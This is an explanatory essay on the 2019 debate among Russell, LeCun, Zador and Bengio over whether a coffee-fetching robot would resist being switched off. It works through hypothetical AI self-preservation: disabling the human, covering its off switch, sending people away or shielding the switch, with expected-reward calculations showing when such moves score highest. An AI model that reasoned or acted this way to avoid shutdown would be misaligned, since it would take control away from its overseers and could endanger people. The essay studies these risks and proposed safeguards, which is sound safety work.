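# Zador's several-objectives answer to Russell's coffee-fetching robot, and Russell's reply

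## The coffee robot and the 2019 Facebook debate

The coffee robot is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) and self-preservation. In it, designers give a robot one goal, fetching coffee, and no survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argues that the robot would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off.

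In September 2019 Russell defended this argument in a Facebook comment thread. His main opponents were Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep neural networks, loosely moderated the discussion and raised worries of his own. LeCun's side argued that nobody would build a powerful robot with coffee as its only objective, and that the designers would add others, such as not harming people. Russell replied that added objectives leave gaps. Two weeks later The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) reported the exchange to a wider audience.

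### The article and the thread

The disagreement between LeCun and Russell began before the 2019 thread. LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not turn on people, because nobody would build human drives such as self-preservation into them. In a 2017 Vanity Fair interview, Russell called LeCun's view "simply and mathematically false" and said that a robot told to fetch coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

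On 26 September 2019 LeCun and Zador restated their side in a Scientific American opinion piece, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that animals evolved intelligence because it helped them survive and reproduce, goals built deep into the nervous systems of even simple organisms. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". LeCun and Zador think people overlook this because intelligence happened to be the key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. Other intelligent animals don't show the same link between intelligence and dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone; in both species the fighting is largely between males competing for mates. This suggests that dominance is tied more to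 testosterone than to intelligence. LeCun and Zador do expect AI to become a weapon and to displace workers, and they rank both dangers above an accidental takeover.

This point about instincts is hard to fault, but the article does not address whether a machine without the instinct might still behave as if it had one. Alex Turner, who was trying to prove theorems on this subject in 2019, later argued in his *review of debate on instrumental convergence* that even if evolution always produces a survival instinct, it does not follow that whatever did not evolve will lack one. He did credit the article with one good question, which was why a machine's objective must reward the pursuit of power, given that people choose the objective.

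LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, and the argument began in the comments. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, copied much of it there as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Elliot Olds opened by telling LeCun that he had never addressed the worry directly. Olds wrote that people who fear power-seeking AI think power and survival are useful for almost any ultimate goal, so an AI would seek them even if nobody built in a desire for power. His example was a generally intelligent AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown, because shutdown would end its earning, and it would try to become more powerful, because power would help it earn more. Olds said this would happen "unless we do something special to counteract this", and most of what LeCun went on to say concerns that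 condition.

The idea Olds described is called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one pursued for the sake of something else, as a traveller wants a ticket for the sake of the journey. Agents with very different final goals, according to this idea, have reasons to pursue the same instrumental ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* gives the usual list of these goals: control over one's situation, power and resources, staying alive, and keeping others from changing one's desires. It adds the qualification "other things equal", which will be important below.

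Olds could agree with LeCun and Zador's premise in the Scientific American article that intelligence supplies only means and that people supply the goal. He argued that staying switched on is one of those means.

### Russell's example, worked through

Russell supported Olds with a mathematical example, writing that it is "trivial" to construct a toy MDP in which a coffee-fetching robot disables a human.

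A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for what happens. The reward expresses the agent's objective, which is whatever its designers built it to achieve, as a score the agent tries to maximize. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

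In Russell's version, the robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A "human" in the model has some chance, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell gave no numbers, but suppose the coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and there is a 0.1 chance that the human switches the robot off on the way. The robot can set off at once or press the button first.

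- Leave the human alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- Disable the human: 1 × 1 = 1.0

The optimal policy is to press the button. The difference of 0.1 is the robot's self-preservation incentive, the gain in expected reward from preventing its own shutdown. The objective has no term for survival. The incentive comes entirely from the coffee the robot would fail to deliver if it were shut down, and, as LeCun pointed out, the incentive falls to zero once the robot has delivered the coffee.

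Russell said the robot will "necessarily" press the button. He is right within his model, but this depends on several of the model's features, most importantly that pressing the button doesn't reduce the robot's payoff. Suppose it reduces the payoff by *c*, whether through wasted battery, the risk of a fight, or a penalty the designers wrote into the objective. Disabling the human is then worth 1 − *c*, which beats the 0.9 from leaving the human alone only if *c* is below 0.1. For a coffee worth *V* and a shutdown chance of *p*, the robot disables the human only if *c* is less than *p* × *V*.

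| Chance of shutdown | Cost of disabling the human | Expected reward, human left alone | Expected reward, human disabled | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | disable |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | 1.0 | disable |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 | disable |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | leave alone |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.95 | leave alone |

If disabling the human carries no penalty, the robot will do it given any chance of shutdown, which is why Russell could write "however small". With any penalty at all, the robot leaves the human alone when the chance of shutdown is small enough. Delay can act as a penalty, because designers often make a reward shrink by a fixed factor for each step the agent has to wait. If pressing the button takes one extra step and the factor is 0.95, disabling the human is worth 0.95 and the robot still does it, but at 0.85 it does not.

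The coffee must also be the only thing the objective rewards. If the objective gives weight to the human's welfare, harming the human lowers the score, and *c* is no longer zero. LeCun's "safeguard terms" would add this kind of weight.

The example also assumes that the robot's model of the world includes the off switch, the human and the button, with correct probabilities. A robot whose model lacked the switch would value both routes to the coffee at 1 and would have no reason to prefer the one that goes through the button.

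Finally, the robot has to be a maximiser, meaning that it finds the optimal policy and follows it. Turner has since added a warning on this point to his own review. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system it trains, because reward shapes a system's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming what the system pursues.

In this calculation, the robot gains by removing the risk of being switched off, whether or not it uses violence. A button that only locks its off switch would also be worth 1.0. A separate article in Scientific American similarly describes the coffee robot as having a strong incentive to disable its off switch "or even" to exterminate anyone who might interfere. The argument that the robot would protect itself is therefore stronger than the argument that it would kill, though a machine that nobody can switch off is still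 a serious problem.

Russell was open about the result being conditional. When Zador asked who says that switching off the human is optimal, Russell answered that it is optimal "in the MDP as I defined it". Read that way, the example is a good counterexample to the claim that a machine without a survival instinct will not protect itself. It does not show how many of the machines people might really build would resemble the one in the model, which LeCun considered the only question worth asking.

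### Would a real coffee machine fit the example?

A month after the thread, the LessWrong post *Fetch The Coffee!* (2019) discussed this gap between the toy example and a real machine. It described LeCun's defence as uncompelling in the form he had given it, and tried to build a better one.

The post begins with questions that the instruction leaves open, such as whose coffee it is, how much to bring, whether it should arrive dry or in solution, whether the robot may freeze it to avoid spills, and whether downloading a photograph of a cup would count. A machine could get these questions right in two ways. Programmers can settle nearly all of them in advance, which produces what the author calls a Javan Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder on top. It might scald an ankle, but it can't freeze the coffee or plot against its owner. Or the machine can work out the answers from a general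 understanding of language and the physical world. The author calls this machine a Promethean Servant, and it could respond equally well to a request to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

The author argues that Russell's example mixes the two kinds of machine. The toy MDP describes a Javan Roomba, for which "switch off the human" is only Button A, and an accident with it resembles an accident with factory machinery. Because the buttons have English labels, the reader may imagine a Promethean Servant, which understands what coffee and killing are. But a Promethean Servant has to infer correctly that the coffee is for the person who asked, that it shouldn't go via Timbuktu and that a photograph of coffee will not do. The thought experiment then requires the same machine, reasoning from the same principles, to conclude that it has succeeded even if it kills someone while fetching the coffee.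 The author is somewhat sceptical of this combination. A machine with enough understanding to be dangerous might get at least some of its safeguards "for free".

Several commenters disagreed, and their best point was that what a machine understands is separate from what it maximises. A Promethean Servant's objective is something like satisfying requests, and coffee is only today's request. Sensible conduct with coffee is therefore weak evidence about what the machine would do to raise its real score. One commenter imagined it behaving perfectly upstairs while breeding, in the basement, a new race of beings that constantly make easy requests. The example is extreme, but the distinction holds. A machine can know that people would object to something, but that knowledge affects its choices only if the objective gives it weight.

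Another comment was that the Javan Roomba is safe only because people can survey everything it might do and everything in the room where it does it. It would no longer be safe in a room with a pressure plate that launches missiles, or if its range of actions grew beyond what its makers could check. The commenter added that people want general AI precisely for problems whose possible solutions they cannot survey.

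The author granted part of this, but held that the argument now depended on subtle questions of language, competence and willingness to accept correction, and that Russell should not have treated it as trivial. A commenter replied that Russell meant only that such an MDP is trivial to conceive of. Another maintained that the conclusion follows once the agent computes a far-sighted optimal policy over a model close enough to the real world. The author rightly answered, "That assumption is doing a lot of work." Russell's "necessarily" depends on the same assumption. Turner's review reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. He wrote that the participants should have been debating how likely it is, given a realistic environment and some beliefs about which objectives an AI might have, that seeking power is optimal or that training produces a system which seeks it.

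### Who argued what

The surviving record only partly supports crediting Zador with the reply that a robot with several objectives would leave its off switch alone. Pace's transcript does not contain the argument in Zador's own words, and neither does a second copy of the thread, Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, which adds a few comments that Pace left out and drops some that he kept. It was LeCun who proposed "safeguard terms in the objective". Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, proposed "guidelines and priorities" so that a machine would understand that coffee is not worth a human life.

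Zador's contribution to the several-objectives answer was mostly agreement. He wrote that he agreed with "most of what Yann wrote" about Russell's concern, then made a different argument, about whether killing people would be advantageous. Bengio's summary of the debate attributed to both LeCun and Zador the view that people would be stupid not to program in "laws of robotics", and Zador replied that he agreed with much of the summary. The closest he came to giving the answer under his own name was in his article with LeCun, which cites Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, as a goal people could set for a machine. Zador also argued with the AI-safety writer Rob Bensinger when LeCun shared Pace's transcript on Facebook. Neither copy of the original thread includes that exchange, and he may have been more explicit in it.

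Russell himself said there is "no hope" of working out the right value function in advance and putting it into the machine. The word "loopholes" in the thread is LeCun's, from his explanation of why people must be able to modify an objective after the fact. The image of a gap that a sufficiently powerful AI could "exploit" is Bengio's, from his summary of Russell's concern.

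## The case that a robot with several objectives would not protect itself

Adding one term to the robot's objective reverses the result of the coffee example. Suppose the designers take 10 points off the robot's score if it harms a person. The coffee is still worth 1 point, and there is still a 0.1 chance that the human will switch the robot off on the way.

- Leave the human alone: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
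- Disable the human: 1 − 10 = −9

The robot leaves the human alone, and the designers did not have to choose the penalty carefully. Any penalty above 0.1 would have had the same effect. A penalty above 1 works however likely the shutdown is, because the robot can never lose more than one coffee by being shut down. Even if the human were certain to press the switch, the robot would score 0 by allowing it and −9 by harming the human to prevent it. The designers do not have to work out what a human life is worth, as long as the penalty for harming someone is larger than the value of a cup of coffee.

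### Brakes, priorities and the First Law

LeCun thought this was obvious without arithmetic. In the thread that Pace copied as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms. He compared Russell's argument to the true warning that cars without brakes will kill people, and asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?"

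This is hard to dispute as a point about what designers would try to do, since no manufacturer wants to sell a robot that attacks its owner. It is less accurate about how a safeguard term works. Brakes slow a car whatever the engine is doing, but a safeguard term is added into the same total as the reward for fetching coffee, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the robot's job is worth 1,000 and the penalty is still 10. Leaving the human alone is now worth 900 and disabling the human is worth 990, so the robot presses the button. The earnings of Olds's stock-market AI have no ceiling, so they could outgrow any fixed penalty. The designers could cap the reward or raise the penalty, but they would have to see the need for it.

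Rossi's proposal to give the machine priorities works better here. If avoiding harm ranks above fetching coffee, no reward for coffee, however large, can justify a death. Researchers have since built formal versions of this idea. Rossi was more optimistic than Russell about value alignment, the task of getting a machine's objectives to match human values, but she called it "still a research challenge".

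LeCun and Zador had appealed to a ranking of this kind in their Scientific American article when they cited Asimov's First Law, which also forbids a robot to let people come to harm by doing nothing. The article does not explain how a machine could measure harm, and the penalty of 10 depends on such a measure.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else one could explain why orangutans, which would presumably benefit from power as much as any other animal, don't try to dominate one another. The coffee example partly supports him. The robot's incentive to protect itself is *p* × *V*, which cannot exceed *V*, the value of the coffee, while designers can make a safeguard term as large as they like. The orangutans are weaker evidence, because an orangutan does not compute the best plan over its whole future, so its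 lack of ambition may reflect limited planning.

In LeCun's view, people are already machines with many objectives, and the additional objectives mostly keep them from harming others. Someone sent out for coffee has a strong survival instinct and many other wants, and almost never kills anyone on the way. LeCun attributed this to the values that evolution built in, to upbringing and law, and to the desire for social acceptance.

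### Would killing pay?

Zador's main argument in the thread applies even to a robot with only one objective. He asked whether killing would be the best plan for a robot built only to fetch coffee.

He wrote that people may retaliate if the robot is not omnipotent. Suppose that disabling the human brings a 0.3 chance that other people destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee. Disabling the human is then worth 0.7, which is less than the 0.9 from leaving the human alone. The objective in this version contains no penalty for harm, and the robot attacks only if attacking makes it less likely to be stopped.

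This makes retaliation a good deterrent on an ordinary day but a poor one in a crisis. If the human is reaching for the switch and the chance of shutdown has risen to 0.8, leaving the human alone is worth 0.2 to the robot and attacking is worth 0.7. Retaliation also can't deter the robot if people would arrive an hour after it delivers the coffee, because by then it has nothing to lose.

Zador suggested raising the risk to the robot by building "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose sole objective would be to stop other robots from killing humans. LeCun had made a similar proposal. He claimed that a machine designed only to neutralise a rogue AI would win "every time" if it had comparable computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He added that even a super-intelligent machine would be open to physical attack, much as a virus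 can kill a person without being clever.

Russell called the solution "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association, the American gun-rights lobby, would approve. LeCun, unsure whether Russell meant him or Zador, replied that such measures were a fallback in case the safeguard terms somehow failed. Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors might leave people worse off, since they would carry weapons and could also have badly specified objectives. LeCun told Bengio that defensive AI would be more like a police force than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Bengio's worry still seems right, and Zador's description makes the problem worse. An armed protector robot with a single objective has the same reason to guard its switch as the coffee robot, because it cannot protect anyone while it is off.

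Zador also considered an omnipotent robot, which would not need to fear retaliation. He wrote that it would have infinitely many ways to survive other than killing everyone, such as putting a force field around the off switch. He concluded that the scenarios in which killing everyone is optimal are probably "close to a set of measure 0". In mathematics, a random draw has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero, even though the set may not be empty.

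Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. He compared the objection to denying that 2+2=4 because the total would change if one 2 were replaced with a 3. Zador said this was not quite his point, and compared the problem instead to finding X and Y such that X+Y=4. In this analogy, the killer coffee robot corresponds to X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a solution, but not a natural or likely one. Zador argued that people think of killing first because it is one of humanity's own default solutions.

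Russell was right that retaliation changes the payoffs, so it cannot refute a result about the original ones. Zador was also right that one example is little evidence of how common such cases are, but his analogy works only if something makes the odd-looking answer less likely. Both pairs of numbers satisfy the equation equally well, and the preference for small ones comes from people. A robot that maximises a score will follow the highest-scoring plan, however strange it looks, so strangeness deters it only if it lowers the score. Retaliation would lower the score, which makes it a better argument than the analogy with the equation. Neither argument shows that the robot would let anyone switch it off, and the force field is itself a form of self-protection.

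### How many objectives favour staying on?

Zador's "measure 0" is a claim about probability, though he gave no way to calculate it. Turner thought the whole debate should have been about the probability of power-seeking. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (December 2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues presented what they call the first formal theory of the question. They cite LeCun and Zador's article and the Facebook thread for the view that fears of power-seeking AI come from treating machines as if they were human.

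The theory keeps the states and actions of an MDP but covers which actions are optimal across many different reward functions. In this theory, a state gives an agent more power if the agent can do better on average over those reward functions by starting there. Turner's informal account, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), uses a game in which the player can end up with candy, a chocolate bar or a hug. If each is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, a player who can reach only one of them can expect 1/2, while a player who can choose among all three can expect 3/4.

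The result about shutdown comes from counting the ways to assign rewards. Suppose the robot can end up permanently switched off or permanently in one of three rooms. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and the switched-off state gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, a robot that maximises its average reward over the long run will avoid shutdown. With 99 rooms, it would accept shutdown in only one case out of a hundred.

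The general theorem applies to any reward function. Shuffling its rewards among the states produces at least as many versions that make it optimal to avoid ending up in a given final state as versions that make that state optimal. A shut-down machine is stuck in one state, while a running one can usually reach many, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay on. Similarly, in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

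The theorem also covers robots with several objectives, because a reward function can combine coffee, safety and anything else into one number for each state. Zador's intuition therefore looks wrong when applied to self-protection, because if every shuffled objective counts equally, the robot would accept shutdown under only a minority of them. But his actual claim was about killing, which the theorem does not address. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

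The theorem also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy and sees the whole state of a world with finitely many states. The shutdown result further assumes that the agent gives the distant future as much weight as the present and that it cannot leave the shutdown state. The definition of power does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one small environment in the paper, with rewards drawn at random, the move that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

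From LeCun's side, the theorem's weakest assumption is that the shuffled objectives count equally, because designers don't choose objectives by shuffling them. The paper acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but adds that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. LeCun was talking about the objectives that competent people would choose, and a theorem about most possible objectives cannot show how a robot given one of those few would behave.

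Turner has since become much more critical of the work. In May 2023 he added a note to his informal account, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, the same mistake he flagged in his review of the debate. He pointed readers to a follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which requires only that the agent's decision-making be retargetable, not that the agent be optimal. Retargetable means roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the decision-making towards different outcomes. The paper proves this for any process that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

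Turner's criticism is a problem for LeCun too. If a trained system does not necessarily adopt its reward as a goal, then rewarding a machine for fetching coffee may not make it guard its off switch, but penalizing it for harming people may not make it avoid harming them either.

### LeCun's built-in guardrails

LeCun's later designs partly address this difficulty, because the machine would use its objectives every time it acts. The forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes his 2022 description of an "intrinsic cost" module, where designers can hard-wire basic drives. One of his examples is a drive towards empathy, which makes the machine feel "good" when it perceives joy in nearby humans.

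In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2023) divides the machine's cost function in two. A task objective measures how far the machine is from its goal, and a guardrail objective consists of "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The machine predicts the outcome of each possible sequence of actions and looks for the sequence that minimises both. A plan that involves knocking someone over would therefore score badly before the robot moved. "Immutable" presumably means that the machine cannot change the terms, since LeCun had insisted in 2019 that people must be able to change them.

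He returned to the proposal in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI "maternal instincts". Hinton accepts much of Russell's premise. Rogelberg (2025), *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, describes his idea in its headline as a counter to AI's goal to "get more control". The TechSpot writer midian182 reported in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* that Hinton doubted people could keep smarter machines submissive. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother.

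LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He would hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, "subject to guardrails". The two most important guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he would add many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

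Submission is an important addition because it bears directly on the off switch. A penalty for harm only discourages the robot from attacking the person who wants to switch it off. If the designers also take off 10 points for obstructing a shutdown, locking the switch scores −9 too, and the robot leaves it alone. This is the strongest version of the several-objectives answer, at least in theory, but it depends on the machine predicting accurately and on the guardrail terms detecting every form of obstruction. LeCun's design is also closer than most trained systems to the planner in Russell's example, since it searches for the actions with the best score.

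LeCun, now executive chairman of AMI Labs, still expects people to stay in charge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says machines will eventually match human intelligence in every domain, and compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants. They may be better than people at solving individual problems, but "we will still be their boss."

### Zador on balancing objectives

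Zador still wants machines with several objectives, but he no longer seems to think, if he ever did, that adding up their objectives is a good way to build them. In a November 2024 podcast interview, published in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), he described the usual method, in which engineers multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results. He called this a "very impoverished way of representing objectives" and said that it is brittle and has not worked particularly well.

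A penalty of 10 for hurting someone would not stop the coffee robot from attacking when the job is worth 1,000, so the designers might raise the penalty to a million to be safe. But suppose the robot has a one in 100,000 chance of accidentally hurting someone each time it crosses the kitchen. The expected penalty for each trip is then 10, ten times the value of the coffee, so the robot would not fetch the coffee or do anything else useful.

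Zador argued that animals are better at balancing several objectives. A hungry animal looks for food but stops when a predator appears, however hungry it is. Social animals also have social objectives that can be as compelling as hunger. Evolution can add new objectives that work properly with the old ones, but Zador said nobody knows how this happens in biology or how to do it in a machine. Middlebrooks asked why anyone would want a machine with so many competing drives. Zador replied that he wanted a robot that washes his dishes, doesn't step on him, and does something appropriate if his house catches fire.

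In his later work, this is the closest Zador comes to the argument about the coffee robot. The machine it describes still has some drive to survive. Animals balance fleeing from predators against other objectives, and Zador said he would not want his robot to walk into a lava pit. He thought designers could turn the drive down, as evolution has in ants, which readily sacrifice themselves for the colony. He also recalled that Asimov's laws require a robot to protect itself, but only when this does not conflict with protecting people or obeying them. A robot built that way would look after itself and still let its owner switch it off. Zador added that "maybe we need something richer than that."

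By January 2026 he was looking to social instincts. In a short personal statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, he notes that social animals cooperate, share and sometimes act selflessly. People have harnessed those instincts through domestication. He suggests in one sentence that this could inspire ways to align AI, but does not say how it would work.

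*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses related ideas at greater length. Zador is the last of its fifteen listed authors and Patrick Mineault is the corresponding author, so particular passages may not be Zador's. The paper reviews proposals to infer the brain's reward functions from data, and to build guardrails into AI by retracing evolution. It describes many such proposals as embryonic. It also warns that a naive copy of the human brain would reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths. It recommends copying only selected properties, such as the capacity for cooperation, though somebody would still have to select them.

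## Russell's reply that added objectives leave gaps

A penalty for harming people stops the coffee robot from attacking the human, but a robot in a real kitchen would have other ways to stay on. Suppose it can slide a cover over its off switch, which hurts nobody and uses battery power worth 0.01 of a coffee.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.9
- Cover the switch: 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The robot covers the switch. The designers can take off 10 points for that too, but the robot might then send the human out on an errand until the coffee is ready, losing only 0.02 points. That scores 0.98, which still beats 0.9. Each new penalty removes one way of avoiding shutdown but leaves the 0.1 gain from avoiding it, so the robot moves on to whichever remaining way loses the fewest points.

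This patching can succeed. The designers have finished once every remaining way of avoiding shutdown would lose the robot more than the 0.1 it stands to gain, and with a simple robot in a bare kitchen they might well manage this. A more capable robot takes more work, because it has more ways to avoid shutdown and loses less by using each one. A more valuable job also takes more work. If the job is worth 1,000, the robot gains 100 by avoiding shutdown, which outweighs the battery power that almost any trick would use.

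Zador's force field around the off switch is another such means, and Russell replied that this outcome, too, was one to avoid.

### The loophole principle

Richard Mallah, another participant in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, made the general point that there are "too many caveats to explicitly add each to an objective function". He added that people have strong commercial reasons to sell AI before they have got it right. Russell blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people build machines to optimise a fixed objective that they assume is fully known. He saw no hope of working out the right objective "offline", before the machine runs.

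Russell gave a fuller argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on controlling AI. The logician Moshe Vardi had proposed a simple fix for the coffee robot: change its goal to fetching the coffee while not disabling its off switch. Russell replied that the robot could leave the switch working but keep people away from it, by surrounding it with a piranha-infested moat or zapping anyone who came near. He compared writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have tried and failed to do for thousands of years, and wrote that the best way to prevent tax avoidance is to make sure that the taxpayer wants to pay. His "loophole principle" holds that if a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, "mere humans" will generally be unable to write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent.

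The book also directly answers the idea that several objectives would keep one another in check. The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued that choosing actions that best satisfy conflicting goals is part of intelligence itself, so engineers could hardly forget to include it. Russell agreed that machines can balance conflicting goals, and noted that decision theory has covered this since its early days. But he objected that a machine's goals don't cover everything people care about, and nothing in the standard model makes the machine take the rest into account.

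The loophole principle is a generalisation from experience, and tax law supports it only in part. Governments collect a lot of money under laws full of loopholes, because one taxpayer can do only limited damage and the legislature can amend the law the next year. A gap in a machine's objective would be disastrous only if the machine were powerful enough to do great harm through it before anyone closed it.

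### Why closing every gap means writing down everything

The penalty for sending people on errands shows why designers must keep adding patches. An owner may want the robot to remind her to post a letter, even if this takes her away from the switch. To penalise only the bad errands, the designers must separate the ones she would welcome from the ones that serve the robot, and weigh a wasted half-hour against a late coffee. They must make similar judgements about noise, privacy, electricity and anything else the robot can affect while fetching the coffee. The robot will sacrifice anything they leave out for the smallest gain elsewhere, and it will make the wrong trade if they give something the wrong weight. Closing every gap therefore requires a full value specification, a complete list of what people care about with the right trade-offs between the items.

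Russell's example of an omission is the colour of the sky. A machine managing the climate might be given information on how much people care about sea level, rainfall, hurricanes and many other things. It would turn the sky orange if doing so slightly improved its overall results on them.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, accepts that the standard model is reasonable when people can completely specify the objectives that matter "within the machine's scope of action". A vacuum cleaner or a chess program may meet that condition because it can affect only a few things. He thinks capable systems in the real world are very unlikely to meet it.

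### What happens to the goods left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a formal version of this worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. The designers can include only some of them in the robot's objective, which the paper calls a proxy. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

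Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The feed's true value is the sum of the four, but because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. The feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement.

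| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best feed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimisation improves the feed at first, so an early check would look encouraging. It then continues past the best feed, because the proxy doesn't include diversity or well-being. The loss in this example is modest, since the system gains nothing by pushing either of them below zero.

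The general result is that optimising an incomplete proxy eventually makes the person worse off without limit, whichever attributes the designers choose and whatever method the robot uses. This requires two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute matters less the more of it people have. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall so low that the loss outweighs everything gained.

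The theorem counts against adding objectives one at a time, because it applies until the designers have added the last one. But it describes a robot that optimises without end, and a machine that stops after one cup of coffee may never get close to doing harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works that discuss limiting a machine's optimisation power. They also prove that the harm disappears if the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, though they expect such a robot to be hard to build when those attributes are many and unknown.

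### Can people correct the objective as they go?

LeCun did not think designers would get the objective right the first time. He hoped he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He expected machines to be much easier to correct than people or corporations, because engineers can change a machine's objectives directly. Engineers had already fixed safety problems in other technologies, such as early jetliners that lost wings and early cars that had no seat belts.

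LeCun gave his employer, Facebook, as an example. He wrote that it had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. It had also limited clickbait and favoured posts shared by friends over content from publishers. Russell answered that this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a platform that was not very intelligent but reached billions of people for hours a day. He added that the platform was presumably still optimising some fixed objective, inside a corporation built to maximise profit, which meant "we cannot switch it off". LeCun saw nothing remarkable in the story, since the company had seen bad side effects and acted on them.

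Later reporting complicates LeCun's example. In 2018 Facebook rebuilt its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported from internal documents. That year Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed complained to the company that news videos and articles on self-care and animals were struggling to gain attention. BuzzFeed was not a neutral source, because its business depended on Facebook traffic, but Facebook's own researchers wrote in memos that the change was making the feed "an angrier place", according to CJR (2021), the Columbia Journalism Review. Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to history, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*.

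The episode shows a company replacing one flawed proxy with another, even though it could measure the results and had researchers looking for problems. It is not evidence that machines resist correction, because the feed did not resist the update. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the proxy also includes engagement quality as one of its two attributes, yet the community's well-being still falls.

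Their paper gives LeCun qualified support. Regularly updating the robot's objective can guarantee improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and people keep setting the objective to whatever they currently care about most. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not stop them from changing its objective.

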